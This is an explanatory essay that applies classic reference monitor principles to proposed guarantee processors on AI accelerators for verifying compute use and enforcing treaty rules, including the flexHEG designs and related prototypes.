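# Reference monitor principles applied to guarantee processors on AI chips

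## The guarantee processor and the chip it guards

A guarantee processor is a small processor that researchers have proposed placing beside an AI accelerator to check what the accelerator does against agreed rules and, in some versions, to block it when it breaks them. Accelerators, such as Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs, are chips that do most of the computation in training and running AI models. A guarantee processor would let an accelerator's owner prove to a regulator, a customer or a rival state that the owner had kept to a rule. No frontier AI chip has a guarantee processor today.

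Whether a guarantee processor can work depends on whether a small trusted processor can police a large untrusted one, a question security engineers have studied for half a century. The guard has to be small because people can completely check only a small design. The AI accelerator has to be treated as untrusted because its design is usually a trade secret and its owner may well have a reason to cheat. James P. Anderson set the classic standard for such a guard, the reference monitor, in a 1972 report for the US Air Force: every access must go through it, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough to analyse completely.

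In *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Petrie and Aarne (2025) would like the guarantee processor to be powerful enough to recheck the work of one streaming multiprocessor, one of the 192 compute blocks on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerator. That is about half a percent of the guarded chip's computing power, and they think less could work.

### The accelerator and its neighbours

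Several other components connect to an accelerator in a data centre, and data or instructions can get in or out through each connection. The closest is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that hold the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and other data in use. The host CPU, the server's general-purpose processor, launches jobs and sends the accelerator its instructions. Scale-up links, such as Nvidia's NVLink, join accelerators in the same server or rack so they can share one large computation. A network card, or network interface controller (NIC), connects to the slower scale-out network that joins racks into a cluster. A management controller, itself a small computer, lets operators monitor the hardware over a separate network.

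These connections run at very different speeds. For Nvidia's H100, the accelerator generation before Blackwell, Petrie and Aarne give roughly 3 terabytes per second to memory, 900 gigabytes per second over NVLink and 128 gigabytes per second over PCIe, the standard bus that carries traffic towards the wider network. A guard on the memory connection would have to handle more than twenty times the traffic of a guard on the PCIe bus.

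Nvidia's NVL72 is a liquid-cooled system with 72 Blackwell accelerators in one or two racks. Each compute tray holds two boards, each with two accelerators, one CPU and two network cards, so the system has 18 trays, 36 CPUs and 72 network cards. Nine NVLink switches provide fast connections between all the accelerators. The network cards connect over optical cables to the backend network, which links the system to other racks. A separate frontend network connects it to stored data and the internet.

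A frontier training run spreads over many such systems. Meta trained the largest Llama 3 model on 16,000 H100s, the equivalent of more than 220 of these 72-accelerator systems. Petrie and Aarne identify two difficulties in guarding runs like this. First, each accelerator, looked at alone, may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, so enforcing a rule about the whole run requires guards that can combine information from thousands of chips. Second, hardware fails, which makes it hard to keep the machines permanently sealed. Meta's run stopped 466 times in 54 days, and confirmed hardware faults caused 78% of the unexpected interruptions.

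### Proof without a trusted inspector

An AI developer may want to show that it trained a model with less than a certain amount of computing, or that the model passed a safety test, without handing over the model, which may be its most valuable secret. Within one country, an intermediary can sometimes vouch for the developer, and Petrie and Aarne mention cloud providers in that role. Rival states may have no intermediary that they would all allow to look that deeply into their AI programmes.

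In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, an undated essay for the Washington think tank IFP, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple compare the AI market to the used-car market before the odometer. Buyers held back because only sellers knew how far a car had travelled. The comparison may also fit in a way the authors did not intend, since dishonest sellers, who had possession of the cars, learned to wind odometers back. Ammann and Dalrymple also consider verification without new hardware. Zero-knowledge proofs, a cryptographic technique, let one party convince another that a statement is true while revealing nothing else, but for AI workloads they remain "egregiously expensive".

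*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) sketches how hardware could support a claim about computing power. Each guarantee processor counts the floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) that went into an intermediate result and passes the count, as a receipt, to the next processor along with the result. If three devices contributed X, Y and Z operations, the guarantee processors can combine their receipts into one for X + Y + Z, then reduce that to a statement that the total was below some limit L. Only this final statement has to be shared with outsiders.

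Proving a negative requires more evidence. To show that it has not trained any model above a threshold, a developer must produce receipts for everything its chips did, show that none of that work contributed to such a model, and show that the total adds up to the full capacity of its data centres. Petrie and colleagues admit to open problems even in the simpler case, including how to stop a developer from disguising extra computation as training data. There are also things no such device can verify, such as whether a person searching a computer system for weaknesses means to repair or exploit them, because the computation looks the same on the chip either way.

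### The flexHEG proposal

The guarantee processor is part of an August 2024 proposal called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEG. The memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024) set two requirements. There must be no technically viable way to bypass the check and still use the chip, even with sophisticated physical tampering, and decision-makers must be able to change the rules without new hardware. The goal was to show compelling prototypes by the end of 2025.

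A longer interim report, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple, 2024), followed the same month. It described a device "substituting for the missing trusted third party" and called its central part the "secure processor". Ammann and Dalrymple were then at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of speculative research. ARIA commissioned a fuller, three-part report, which the same four people wrote in different combinations. It is dated April 2025, was posted as preprints that June, and calls the secure processor the "guarantee processor".

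The design has two parts, a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure. In the version that Petrie and colleagues describe, the guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the rest of the world, with access to all data and instructions going in or out and to some of the chip's internal state. It encrypts and signs outgoing data so that only an approved recipient can read it. The enclosure surrounds the guarantee processor, the accelerator and the accelerator's memory, and might hold one accelerator or several. If someone tries to break in, its sensors trigger a circuit that wipes the secret keys and, optionally, permanently disables the accelerator. The two parts work independently, partly because, as Petrie and Aarne note, mutually suspicious parties may each want to build one of them.

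The proposal became less ambitious over time. Dalrymple originally conceived of chips that would enforce an internationally agreed ruleset by themselves, with no software bugs and no way for a physical attacker to break in. No authority would need to know who owned a chip or where it was. Petrie and colleagues, Dalrymple among them, concluded that this was probably out of reach for early versions, technically and politically. Nobody can yet define many of the properties that matter precisely enough for a chip to check them against an opponent who is trying to fool it. Trusting a mechanism to be flawless would be hard to justify before it had been widely used, so early devices would need occasional physical inspection, and inspectors would need a register of owners and locations. The 2025 report therefore treats automatic enforcement as one possible setting and gives equal space to devices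 that only help owners prove what they did.

### Three uses and their adversaries

How much a guarantee processor has to withstand depends on its job, and the jobs differ more than the single name suggests.

Reporting past use is the least demanding task for a guarantee processor. It checks what the accelerator did and signs a certificate that the owner can show to anyone. It does not have to stop a forbidden computation, as long as whoever ran it cannot hide it. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for this purpose, meaning one that cannot be opened on many devices without somebody noticing. Even updates can be voluntary, because each certificate identifies the set of rules it covers.

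The opponent here is a covert adversary, one that cheats only if it expects to go undetected. A company has to worry about whistleblowers, so it can involve only a few trusted employees, and it can tamper only with as many chips as it could plausibly report lost. Such a company could still do a lot. Petrie and Aarne point to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which dozens of employees helped rig cars to pass their tests. A state could assign hundreds of specialists, and it may also have helped design or manufacture the guarantee devices, which would let it plant a weakness that only it knows about.

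Limiting future use is harder. The guarantee processor must be able to control the accelerator as well as observe it, because the limit has to hold even if the owner later changes its mind. A state that decides to leave a treaty becomes an overt adversary, which breaks the rules openly and is not deterred by seals that reveal tampering. The enclosure must therefore disable the accelerator before attackers can disable the guarantee processor. There may be thousands of attackers, and they may have the hardware in their own buildings for as long as they like.

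Owners could also evade new rules less conspicuously by refusing updates. Petrie and Aarne propose expiring licences to counter this. An accelerator would stop working if its licence had expired or its rules were older than the licence allowed. With a three-month licence, an owner could ignore a new rule for up to three months. Shorter licences would reduce that delay but make more work for operators.

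A guarantee processor that can stop an accelerator also puts the accelerator's owner at risk. A rival with hidden access to it could shut down a country's AI chips, or corrupt their results so subtly that nobody traced the errors, much as the Stuxnet malware did to Iranian centrifuges. *flexHEG*, a February talk by Dalrymple (2025), addresses this by setting out what the owner and the governing authority must each be able to trust, since either could attack the protections the other relies on. The owner must be able to rely on the device never to leak its data or interfere with its results, and needs assurance that the authority cannot secretly shut the chip down outside the published policy. The authority must be able to rely on the device to withhold computation when the rules require, whatever the owner tries. Under physical attack, the device should "fail bricked", that is, become useless.

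When the goal is instead to protect the owner's secrets, the device serves the owner. The adversaries are outside thieves and rogue employees, who usually want the model's weights. If the device detects tampering, it should erase its keys and data and make sure someone finds out. For example, each accelerator could regularly send an "all OK" signal, whose absence would prompt an investigation.

The number of devices an attacker must defeat also differs. Stealing a model might take one compromised device, while Petrie and Aarne estimate that escaping a licensing scheme could mean modifying thousands or even millions. An enclosure that takes an attacker weeks of laboratory work per chip to defeat could therefore be good enough to enforce a treaty but too weak to protect model weights. This applies only to physical attacks, because a flaw in the guarantee processor's code, once found, might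 be exploitable on every chip in the fleet with little extra effort.

Petrie and Aarne use this reasoning to set a modest standard, that circumvention should not be worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. This is much weaker than the 2024 memo's requirement that there be no viable bypass, and also weaker than Anderson's standard. The modest standard seems reasonable for covert cheats, who also risk being caught by inspectors, spies or informers. An overt adversary doesn't fear getting caught, so nearly all the protection has to come from the hardware.

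### The state of the idea by late 2026

Most existing work is design work, with some funding and a few modest demonstrators. In the second half of 2024 the Survival and Flourishing Fund ran a grant round for flexHEG research. According to SFF (2024), the round served Jaan Tallinn, the Future of Life Institute and Blake Borgeson as funders. SFF's call for proposals, *Application Announcement* (2024), asked applicants to read at least the memo first. A separate undated notice, *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, offered funding for the wider family of such devices and favoured designs that check compliance locally.

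In the 2024 interim report, Petrie and colleagues wrote that work had begun on a proof of concept made of off-the-shelf parts, at under $5,000 a unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. Petrie and Aarne also mention an existing prototype that takes high-resolution measurements of an accelerator's power use. Such a device can help corroborate a claim about a workload, but the accelerator's communication with the outside world does not pass through it.

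The estimated costs of further development are not enormous by chip industry standards. Petrie and Aarne outline a programme that would cost $10 million to $100 million, including 10 to 40 person-years to design the guarantee processor. Ammann and Dalrymple ask for about $30 million over three years, which they think is enough to produce a mature prototype that industry could take over.

Time is the tighter constraint. Petrie and Aarne wanted devices ready for large-scale deployment by 2027, in time for the data centres now being built. But if accelerator makers build the guard into their own designs, they roughly estimate that guarded chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace unguarded ones at the frontier. Work begun in April 2025 would have finished between the end of 2028 and early 2033. They think it could be faster to modify or replace a part that operators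 can already swap, preferably the network card, which could take two to four years if integration is easy.

GUARD is a US defence project to build a secure GPU module for use in the field. The US Department of Defense's *Secure Edge* (2025) describes a team under Northrop Grumman that pairs commercial Nvidia GPUs with a separate security component, which confirms that the environment is safe before enabling the GPU. In August 2026, the US microelectronics consortium MMEC (2026) still described the prototype in the future tense. GUARD resembles a guarantee processor in that a small trusted part switches a large commercial chip on or off. But it protects the owner's data from an enemy who captures the hardware, and the owner does not need to prove anything to others.

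Other proposals place the guard away from the chip. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) considers network taps, which copy passing traffic for later inspection, and rates them very difficult to fit to an accelerator's memory or NVLink connections. Taps on network cards and switches are easier to install but capture less of what the accelerators are doing. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) would place taps at the data centre wall, on every wire that carries information between the cluster and the outside world, and record a cryptographic fingerprint of the traffic. An auditor could later demand the data behind any fingerprint and have a separate facility check it for compliance.

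Their design uses no processor that both sides must trust. It relies on passive optical splitters and, where it needs random numbers, on coin-flip protocols between the parties. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small engineering team for a few months. The accelerators inside the boundary would run with no processor guarding them, and the auditor would learn about their work only from what crossed the boundary.

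## The reference monitor and its three requirements

Around 1970 the US Air Force faced a problem similar to the one guarantee processors are meant to solve. Computers were expensive, so it wanted people with different security clearances, including some with none, to share one machine. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) describes what a panel of ten specialists thought was needed to do this safely. Their plan centred on the reference monitor.

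### A hostile user who can write programs

The usual defence until then was isolation. Ware (1970), in *Security Controls for Computer Systems*, a report that Anderson had also worked on, described this as moving the entire system to a place that outsiders could hardly penetrate. If everyone inside has clearance for the most secret file on the machine, there are no insiders to worry about, at least on paper. (Anderson conceded that in some known espionage cases the spy had held a clearance.)

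Sharing the machine more widely breaks this defence. Anderson called the new threat the malicious user, someone with a legitimate account who writes programs to get at other people's data. The danger is the same whether this person is a foreign agent or a disgruntled employee. The operating system, which runs the machine and keeps its users apart, is itself a program in the same computer, so a user whose program can alter it controls the whole machine.

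Anderson estimated that someone who knew the target system could find and exploit a flaw in almost any commercial computer within a month, for less than $3,000. Fixing all the known flaws would only raise the cost of an attack to about $8,000, because at least one unknown flaw would remain. In one then-recent case, a user and a manufacturer had spent 10 to 15 person-years repairing and retesting a single system, with more than 250 changes.

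Testers also couldn't prove a system safe by attacking it. If a team of hired attackers gets in, it has found a flaw, but if it fails, the owner still doesn't know whether the system is secure. Every such team Anderson knew of had succeeded. He concluded that designers had to build security in from the start, around a part of the system that people could check.

### Subjects, objects and references

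A reference is any attempt by a program to use something in the computer, for example to read a file, write to memory or run another program. The program making the attempt is the subject, and the thing it tries to use is the object. A program is a subject when it reads a file and an object when another program runs it.

The rules about who may do what form a table, the access matrix, which Anderson took from work by Graham and Denning. Suppose that a weather clerk and a war planner share a computer:

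| | Weather file | Deployment file | Printing program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk's program | read, write | no access | execute |
| Planner's program | read | read, write | execute |

The reference monitor is the idea that something compares every reference with this table and allows only what the table permits. Anderson gave a separate name, the reference validation mechanism, to the hardware and software that do this in a real machine. He set three requirements for the mechanism, in this order:

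- It "must be tamper proof".
- It "must always be invoked".
- It must be "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests", and he added of these tests "the completeness of which can be assured".

Anderson regarded the need for tamperproofness as obvious, since nobody can rely on a check that an attacker can change. In the second volume of his study, he counted changes made "manually" or by a program as tampering.

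The requirement that the mechanism always be invoked applies to the operating system too. He argued that if designers suspend the check for some programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. An exemption therefore increases the amount of code that people have to trust.

The mechanism must be small enough for someone to establish that it works correctly in all cases and is always invoked. Otherwise there is no basis for certifying the system. Anderson never said how small that is. In one place he wrote that it must be possible to prove the mechanism correct, and in another that it must be possible to test it, "exhaustively if necessary". A mechanism could meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

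The second requirement is now usually called complete mediation, a name that comes from Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 tutorial, *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Saltzer had worked on Multics, an early shared computer system designed with unusual attention to security. According to Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* (2012), the tutorial grew out of a 1974 article in which Saltzer listed five design principles drawn from Multics. The tutorial lists eight, including complete mediation, the rule that "every access to every object must be checked for authority".

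Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of complete mediation, that every access must be checked, applies during startup, crash recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. Another of their principles, economy of mechanism, roughly corresponds to Anderson's size requirement. None of their eight principles corresponds to tamperproofness, though Saltzer and Schroeder assume it throughout their examples.

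### Three ways to lose the deployment file

Each requirement can fail while the other two hold. Suppose the clerk's program tries to open the deployment file. The mechanism checks the table, finds no permission and refuses.

The clerk may find a way round the check. The operating system might include a copying service that runs with checks suspended because it has to reach everyone's files. The clerk's program calls that service to copy the deployment file into the clerk's own area, then reads the copy. Nobody has altered the mechanism, and it may be correct, but it never checked the service's access to the deployment file.

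Or every access may go through the check, including those by the copying service, but the table is stored in memory that the clerk's program can write to. The program adds "read" to its own row and repeats the request, and the mechanism, working as designed, approves it. Anderson had a similar worry about a real computer, the Burroughs 6700. It kept some of its access records where user programs could reach them, so it was very hard to be sure that nobody had changed them.

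In the remaining case the check covers everything and nobody can alter it, but it runs to hundreds of thousands of instructions. A mistake somewhere in them may cause the mechanism to consult the planner's row instead of the clerk's when a file name has an unusual length. Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out that ordinary use will not expose such a mistake, because ordinary users don't look for improper ways in. Even if the code contains no mistake, the Air Force would have no good reason to believe that the mechanism is secure.

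Anderson examined a real system that failed all three requirements, the Honeywell HIS 635 computer running the GCOS III operating system. The hardware had a bounds register, which confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call on the operating system to read or write files, and most of GCOS III ran with the bounds check turned off, so the check was not always invoked. Even if GCOS III itself is counted as the checking mechanism, it and its supporting software came to between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely. The system was not tamperproof either, since several teams had already broken in.

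### Why the requirements need each other

In a shared computer, complete mediation also makes the mechanism tamper-proof. Saltzer and Schroeder explained this with a simple machine. Its "descriptor register" holds the lowest memory address that the running program may use and the number of locations it may use from there. Extra hardware on the path to memory checks every address against these two numbers. A program whose area starts at 40,000 and runs for 10,000 locations cannot read address 70,000.

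The register can confine a program to its own memory only if the program cannot load new numbers into the register. The processor therefore lets the register change only when a bit called the privileged state bit is on. A user's program can turn this bit on only with an instruction that at the same time hands control to the supervisor, a trusted program. The supervisor keeps the table of every user's limits in its own memory. The same check that separates users from one another keeps their programs from reaching this table.

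A failure of one requirement tends to cause a failure of another. An attacker who finds an unchecked path to memory can use it to rewrite the table, and one who can alter the mechanism can remove the instruction that calls it. Nobody can tell whether either attack is possible without analysing the mechanism.

The requirements also make each other harder to meet. Covering every access includes all devices, recovery procedures and maintenance tools, and each of these adds something to analyse. Protecting the mechanism also adds parts. Even Saltzer and Schroeder's simple machine needs three protection mechanisms, one for the users' programs, one for the register and one for the privileged state bit.

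The need for speed adds to the difficulty, because programs refer to memory constantly. Anderson thought a check written in software might be fast enough for some applications, such as a system in which users could only query a database, but that general programming would need checks in hardware. People must then verify that hardware too. Saltzer and Schroeder advised scepticism about saving time by checking once and remembering the answer, because the remembered answer becomes wrong when someone's permission changes, unless the system updates it too.

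### Kernels and the trusted computing base

The reference monitor and the reference validation mechanism are often confused with the security kernel. In Anderson's main use of the term, the security kernel includes the reference validation mechanism along with the parts that control who can log in and record what each user may do. In a footnote he defined it more narrowly, as software only, and later writers have also used the term inconsistently.

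The trusted computing base is broader than the kernel. The *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (Department of Defense, 1985) uses the term for all the security-relevant portions of a system. If an application enforces some of the rules itself, it belongs to the trusted computing base, along with the parts of the operating system it relies on. A badly designed system may therefore have a small kernel and a very large trusted computing base. In the example, the code that compares the clerk's request with the table belongs to the reference validation mechanism, while the login program that checks the clerk's identity belongs to the kernel but not to that mechanism.

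Anderson proposed building a prototype around a kernel for about $8 million over six years. He estimated that the Air Force was wasting about $100 million a year working around insecure machines, for example by buying separate computers for secret work. His panel recommended Multics as the starting point. The Air Force began to redesign Multics around a kernel but ended the project later in the decade, before the kernel was finished.

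In the 1980s the reference monitor concept became government policy. The Department of Defense's criteria, known as the Orange Book, sorted computer systems into four divisions, from D at the bottom to A at the top. From division B upwards, developers had to provide evidence that they had implemented the concept. Class B3 applied all three requirements to the trusted computing base and required designers to leave out code not needed for security. Class A1, the highest, had the same protective features as B3 but required stronger proof, including a formal specification of the design and mathematical verification of it.

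By then the department had dropped the word "small" from the size requirement, which it now interpreted to mean that the trusted computing base must be "of sufficiently simple organization and complexity" to permit complete analysis and tests. This seems reasonable, since a long but regular design may be easier to check than a short, tangled one, but it also gave evaluators more room to disagree. The department still warned that confidence falls as the amount of trusted code grows.

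The US Department of Defense's Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria placed systems with retrofitted security in the lower classes because they are hard to evaluate. When designers add protection to an existing system, the trusted computing base spreads over most of that system, and nobody can analyse it fully. Evaluators then have to rely on tests, which can never be exhaustive for something as complex as a computer.

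A few products did reach the highest rating, A1. The first was Honeywell's SCOMP, a minicomputer with extra protection hardware beneath a small kernel, in the mid-1980s. Digital Equipment Corporation built an A1-grade kernel for its VAX computers under Steven Lipner, who had sat on Anderson's panel. The kernel ran existing operating systems in separate virtual machines, and it worked well enough that its developers did much of their own programming on it. Digital cancelled it in 1990, before selling it, because the company expected too few customers. A system of moderate size could meet the three requirements, but this took years of specialised work that most buyers would not pay for.

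Ordinary practice moved even further from Anderson's requirements. Smith's 2012 paper *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder's 1975 Design Principles* found that some of the eight principles, such as giving each program the least privilege it needs, had become staples of security work. But simplicity and complete mediation, the two closest to those requirements, "have failed to thrive". Kernels with machine-checked proofs have since made verification more feasible, but they remain exceptions.

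### What the 1972 model took for granted

The model depends on a processor that its users can trust. In Saltzer and Schroeder's machine, the hostile program supplies instructions, but trusted hardware executes them and sends every address through the comparison. If the processor had a second, unchecked path to memory, even a perfect supervisor program could not protect that memory.

Anderson wrote that the model assumes hardware that works properly or tolerates its own faults, and he thought hardware faults had caused few security problems in practice. He worried more that someone might deliberately plant a trap door, a hidden way past the controls, in the software or the hardware underneath it. He knew of no case where anyone had done so, but saw no technical obstacle to it. As a remedy, he proposed that people with clearances write the security code in a secure environment. For some uses,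 the hardware would also have to come from such an environment. The cleared programmers would also have to check the compiler, which translates human-written code into machine instructions, or check its output independently.

The reference monitor concept depends on others to provide positive identification of every user, protected communications, and adequate physical security for the computer, its terminals and its storage media. Altering the mechanism by hand counted as tampering, but physical security was supposed to prevent it, so the mechanism itself did not have to withstand an attacker with tools.

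Another limit is that the access matrix controls whether a program may read a file but not what the program then does with the contents. Saltzer and Schroeder gave the example of a tax adviser who may see a client's income but must not pass it on to a firm that compiles mailing lists. In 1975 few computer systems tried to enforce such conditions, and those that did enforced them incompletely.

The physical assumption was sensible for the Air Force. The Air Force imagined an attacker at a terminal, perhaps in another city, who could only send the computer programs and data. It also owned the computer, wrote the access rules and wanted the check to work. A company or state that owns AI chips may not have written the rules and may not want the check to work.

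## Applying the definition to an untrusted accelerator

Petrie and Aarne do not describe the guarantee processor as a reference monitor, and no published work seems to, so treating it as one is an inference from its design. The nearest published comparison, *From Intent to Execution Grant* (2026), concerns software and applies the idea to high-risk actions by AI systems. It assumes that the system is deployed with complete mediation, a protected checker and no alternative routes, but achieving these is most of the problem for a guarantee processor.

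### Subjects and objects on a chip

Like a program in Anderson's model, an accelerator can be either a subject or an object. When it sends results to another accelerator, it is the subject, the other accelerator's memory is the object, and the transfer is the reference. When the host CPU launches a job, the CPU's software is the subject and the accelerator is the object.

| What crosses the boundary | Subject | Object | Possible rule |
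|---|---|---|---|
| Intermediate results for another accelerator | accelerator | the other accelerator's memory | only within an approved cluster |
| A job from the host CPU | host software | accelerator | only with a current licence |
| A finished model on its way to storage | accelerator | storage server | only encrypted for approved devices |

One owner controls the accelerator, the host software and usually the machine at the other end of each link, so the sender and receiver can work together against the guarantee processor. On the Air Force's shared computer, by contrast, the war planner did not want to help the weather clerk read the deployment file.

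The flexHEG design includes something close to an access matrix. In the protocol that Petrie and Aarne sketch for forming a cluster, the operator first declares which devices will send data to which. Each guarantee processor finds its recipients on this list, then either requests permission from an outside authority or looks up the recipients' public keys in a local table. It generates a random session key for its outgoing data and sends that key, encrypted, only to the approved recipients. A device without the key can receive the data but not read it, so a missing key corresponds to "no access" in Anderson's table.

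However, the guarantee processor makes this decision only once, when the cluster forms, so later access relies on a remembered decision, a practice Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. If the authority withdrew its approval halfway through a job, the recipient could keep reading until the guarantee processors changed the key. The authority could shorten this period by putting a time limit on its approval.

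### A check that starts at the edge

*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) describes how the processor helps a security kernel protect memory with little overhead. Once the kernel has set a program's limits, the protection hardware lets ordinary memory references through and interrupts the program (a "trap") only when a reference needs the kernel's attention. Schneider adds that a program able to corrupt this filter could defeat the whole mechanism.

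In an accelerator, the filter would be part of the untrusted chip, so the guarantee processor cannot rely on the accelerator to send it every access for checking. The guarantee processor has to check what enters and leaves the accelerator.

Putting the guard inside the accelerator would let it observe much more of what the accelerator does. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small control processors, some of which form a system processor with access to everything in the GPU. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of redundant security blocks through the accelerator, so that an attacker would have to defeat many of them. But it acknowledges that outsiders could trust the result only after a detailed investigation of the design, the manufacturing and the handling of keys. This approach might suit a government that trusts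 the chip designer but not the buyer. It would be less useful to rival states, because at least one of them will distrust the designer. In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues preferred to put the guard on a separate chip, because people with little insight into the accelerator could still audit it.

*WADJET* (El-Hadedy, 2026) describes a prototype of a small guard at a boundary. It is built on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure, next to an ordinary processor and a matrix-multiplication accelerator. The processor normally starts a job by writing 12 values into the accelerator's registers, which specify where the data is, how large the matrices are and when to begin. The accelerator runs whatever job those values specify. The guard is a gate in front of the registers, and the chip is wired so that the processor has no other route to them. A separate board cryptographically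 seals each approved job, and the gate releases a job only after verifying all of it and checking that its approval has not been used before. In tests with a small language model, the gate released all 21,000 approved jobs and none of the 14,700 altered or repeated ones.

El-Hadedy assumes that the software may be hostile but that the accelerator does what its registers specify. In this prototype, the weights, inputs and results travel directly between the accelerator and memory without passing through the gate, and physical attacks are out of scope. A guarantee processor must not trust the accelerator, so it would need to examine much of the traffic that bypasses this gate.

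### Mediating, measuring and attesting

El-Hadedy's gate mediates, meaning nothing reaches the accelerator's registers unless the gate passes it on. Proposals for governing AI chips often group such devices with others that only measure or attest.

A measuring device collects information without sitting on the main data path. One candidate in Petrie and Aarne is the secure control module, a plug-in card that helps manage a server. A modified card could read the board's power use and possibly the accelerator's memory. Operators could swap it in without much disruption, since performance hardly depends on it. But an attacker may find it easier to feed false readings to a card off the main data path, and measuring alone does not stop anything.

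An attesting device signs a statement that others can check. EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, two companies working on proof of training, use keys held in the server's secure hardware to sign a record of the software and data loaded for a job. An auditor who also has the logs can confirm what ran. Petrie and Aarne point out that nothing prevents the developer from running other software on the same chips without recording it.

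Attestation also requires an auditor to compare a device's measurements, such as hashes of its firmware, with reference values that normally come from the hardware's designer. If the auditor distrusts the designer, those values prove little. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that the two sides might create the reference values together by emulating a compliant start-up in a protected computing environment.

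*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) similarly sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement. Its enforcement category includes both constraints that prevent rule-breaking and penalties for it. The penalties would not count as mediation in Anderson's sense because they come after the fact.

A small design change can turn a mediating device into a measuring one. Petrie and Aarne's interlock sits on the data path and would ideally control the encryption of everything that passes. They also mention a version that would be easier to build, which only reads data from a buffer along the way. If the data moves on regardless of the guarantee processor's result, the interlock is measuring, even though it sits on the path.

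### Six premises

The claim that a guarantee processor can prevent forbidden use depends on six premises, and all of them have to be true.

| Premise | What it rests on | What a failure would cost |
|---|---|---|
| Every effect the rules care about crosses the guarded boundary | where designers draw the boundary, which sets the reach of complete mediation | the owner can break the rule entirely inside |
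| The guarantee processor stands on every crossing | complete mediation | the owner uses the unguarded route, and the guard's records still look clean |
| What it sees is enough to decide | knowledge of the computation inside, and limits on hidden communication | it passes forbidden work or blocks permitted work |
| It can block in time | complete mediation at the speed of the link | prevention becomes detection |
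| Nobody can alter it without authority | tamperproofness | the owner can switch off checks or forge certificates |
| It is correct | verifiability | one flaw may work on every device |

Anderson's trusted hardware could check references anywhere in the machine, so he did not need to argue that every effect crosses a boundary. For an accelerator, whether every relevant effect crosses a boundary depends on the rule being enforced and on what the boundary encloses. A boundary around each accelerator exposes the results that accelerators exchange during training, while a boundary around a rack of 72 hides all the traffic within the rack. However, Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be faster to design and deploy. Some forbidden uses send little data across any boundary. If someone puts a forbidden question to a model already loaded on the chip, only the question and the answer need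 to cross.

A crossing can also lack a guard because someone removed the accelerator before the guard was attached. Petrie and colleagues describe this as a major drawback of using a separate chip, since a buyer could divert accelerators in the supply chain. They suggest pairing the two cryptographically so that the accelerator will not run without its own guard. But the accelerator would have to enforce the pairing, which means trusting its designer, at least on this point.

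A guard that checks every crossing can still let through a forbidden combination if it checks each one separately. El-Hadedy simulated an attacker who sends the first few register values from one approved job and the rest from another. A guard that checked each value separately accepted all of them, and in 8,000 of 11,000 attempts the accelerator started with a configuration nobody had approved. In the other 3,000, the mixture matched an approved job. Checking the whole job before releasing any part of it stopped every attempt. An accelerator's owner could similarly combine thousands of permitted transfers into a forbidden training run.

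Holding everything back until the check is complete adds delay. El-Hadedy's gate adds about ten microseconds to the start of a job, which is tolerable because a job description is only 96 bytes. An H100's NVLink connections running at full speed could deliver about nine megabytes in that time. A guard that lets data through before the check is complete can only stop the next transfer, which may be enough against a covert adversary but not against an overt one.

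The damage from an altered guard can spread beyond its own accelerator. In the cluster protocol that Petrie and Aarne describe, each device uses one session key for all its recipients, so an attacker who breaks into one device can read or forge the messages of every device that sends data to it. They suggest that each device occasionally sign its past messages with a private key it never shares, which would expose forgeries.

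El-Hadedy proved 33 properties of the gate for all possible inputs, and the proof took a computer about 15 seconds. The result is encouraging, but the gate's task is easy because the separate board has already approved the exact job, so the gate does not need to analyze what the computation does. A guarantee processor that evaluates workloads itself, under rules that people can update, would need much more code and be much harder to prove correct.

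### Rules that a monitor can enforce

Even a perfect guard could not enforce some rules. Schneider studied mechanisms that monitor each step a system takes and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Reference monitors and firewalls are in this class. Compilers and other tools that analyse a program before it runs are not, because they use information about runs that have not happened.

Suppose that a test $\hat{P}$ decides whether a run is acceptable. Schneider showed that a monitor can enforce a rule only if the rule meets three conditions. It must judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other runs that might have happened. Once a partial run $\tau$ has failed the test, no continuation $\sigma$ may rescue it:

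$$\neg\hat{P}(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall\sigma: \neg\hat{P}(\tau\sigma)$$

And every unacceptable run must fail after some finite number of steps, $i$:

$$\neg\hat{P}(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i: \neg\hat{P}(\sigma[..i])$$

Computer scientists call a rule of this kind a safety property, a term that predates AI safety and has no particular connection to it. Roughly, a safety property states that some identifiable bad thing never happens. One example is "never send a message after reading a secret file", which a monitor can check by tracking only whether the program has read the file. "Every user eventually gets a turn" is not a safety property, because however long someone has waited, their turn might still come.

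A monitor can enforce some obligations if they are rewritten as prohibitions. No monitor can make a developer eventually test a model, but a guarantee processor could block further training until the developer has done so. Petrie and colleagues propose a similar rule, in which devices require regular capability evaluations and stop training if a model scores above a threshold. Expiring licences turn the duty to install updates into a prohibition in the same way.

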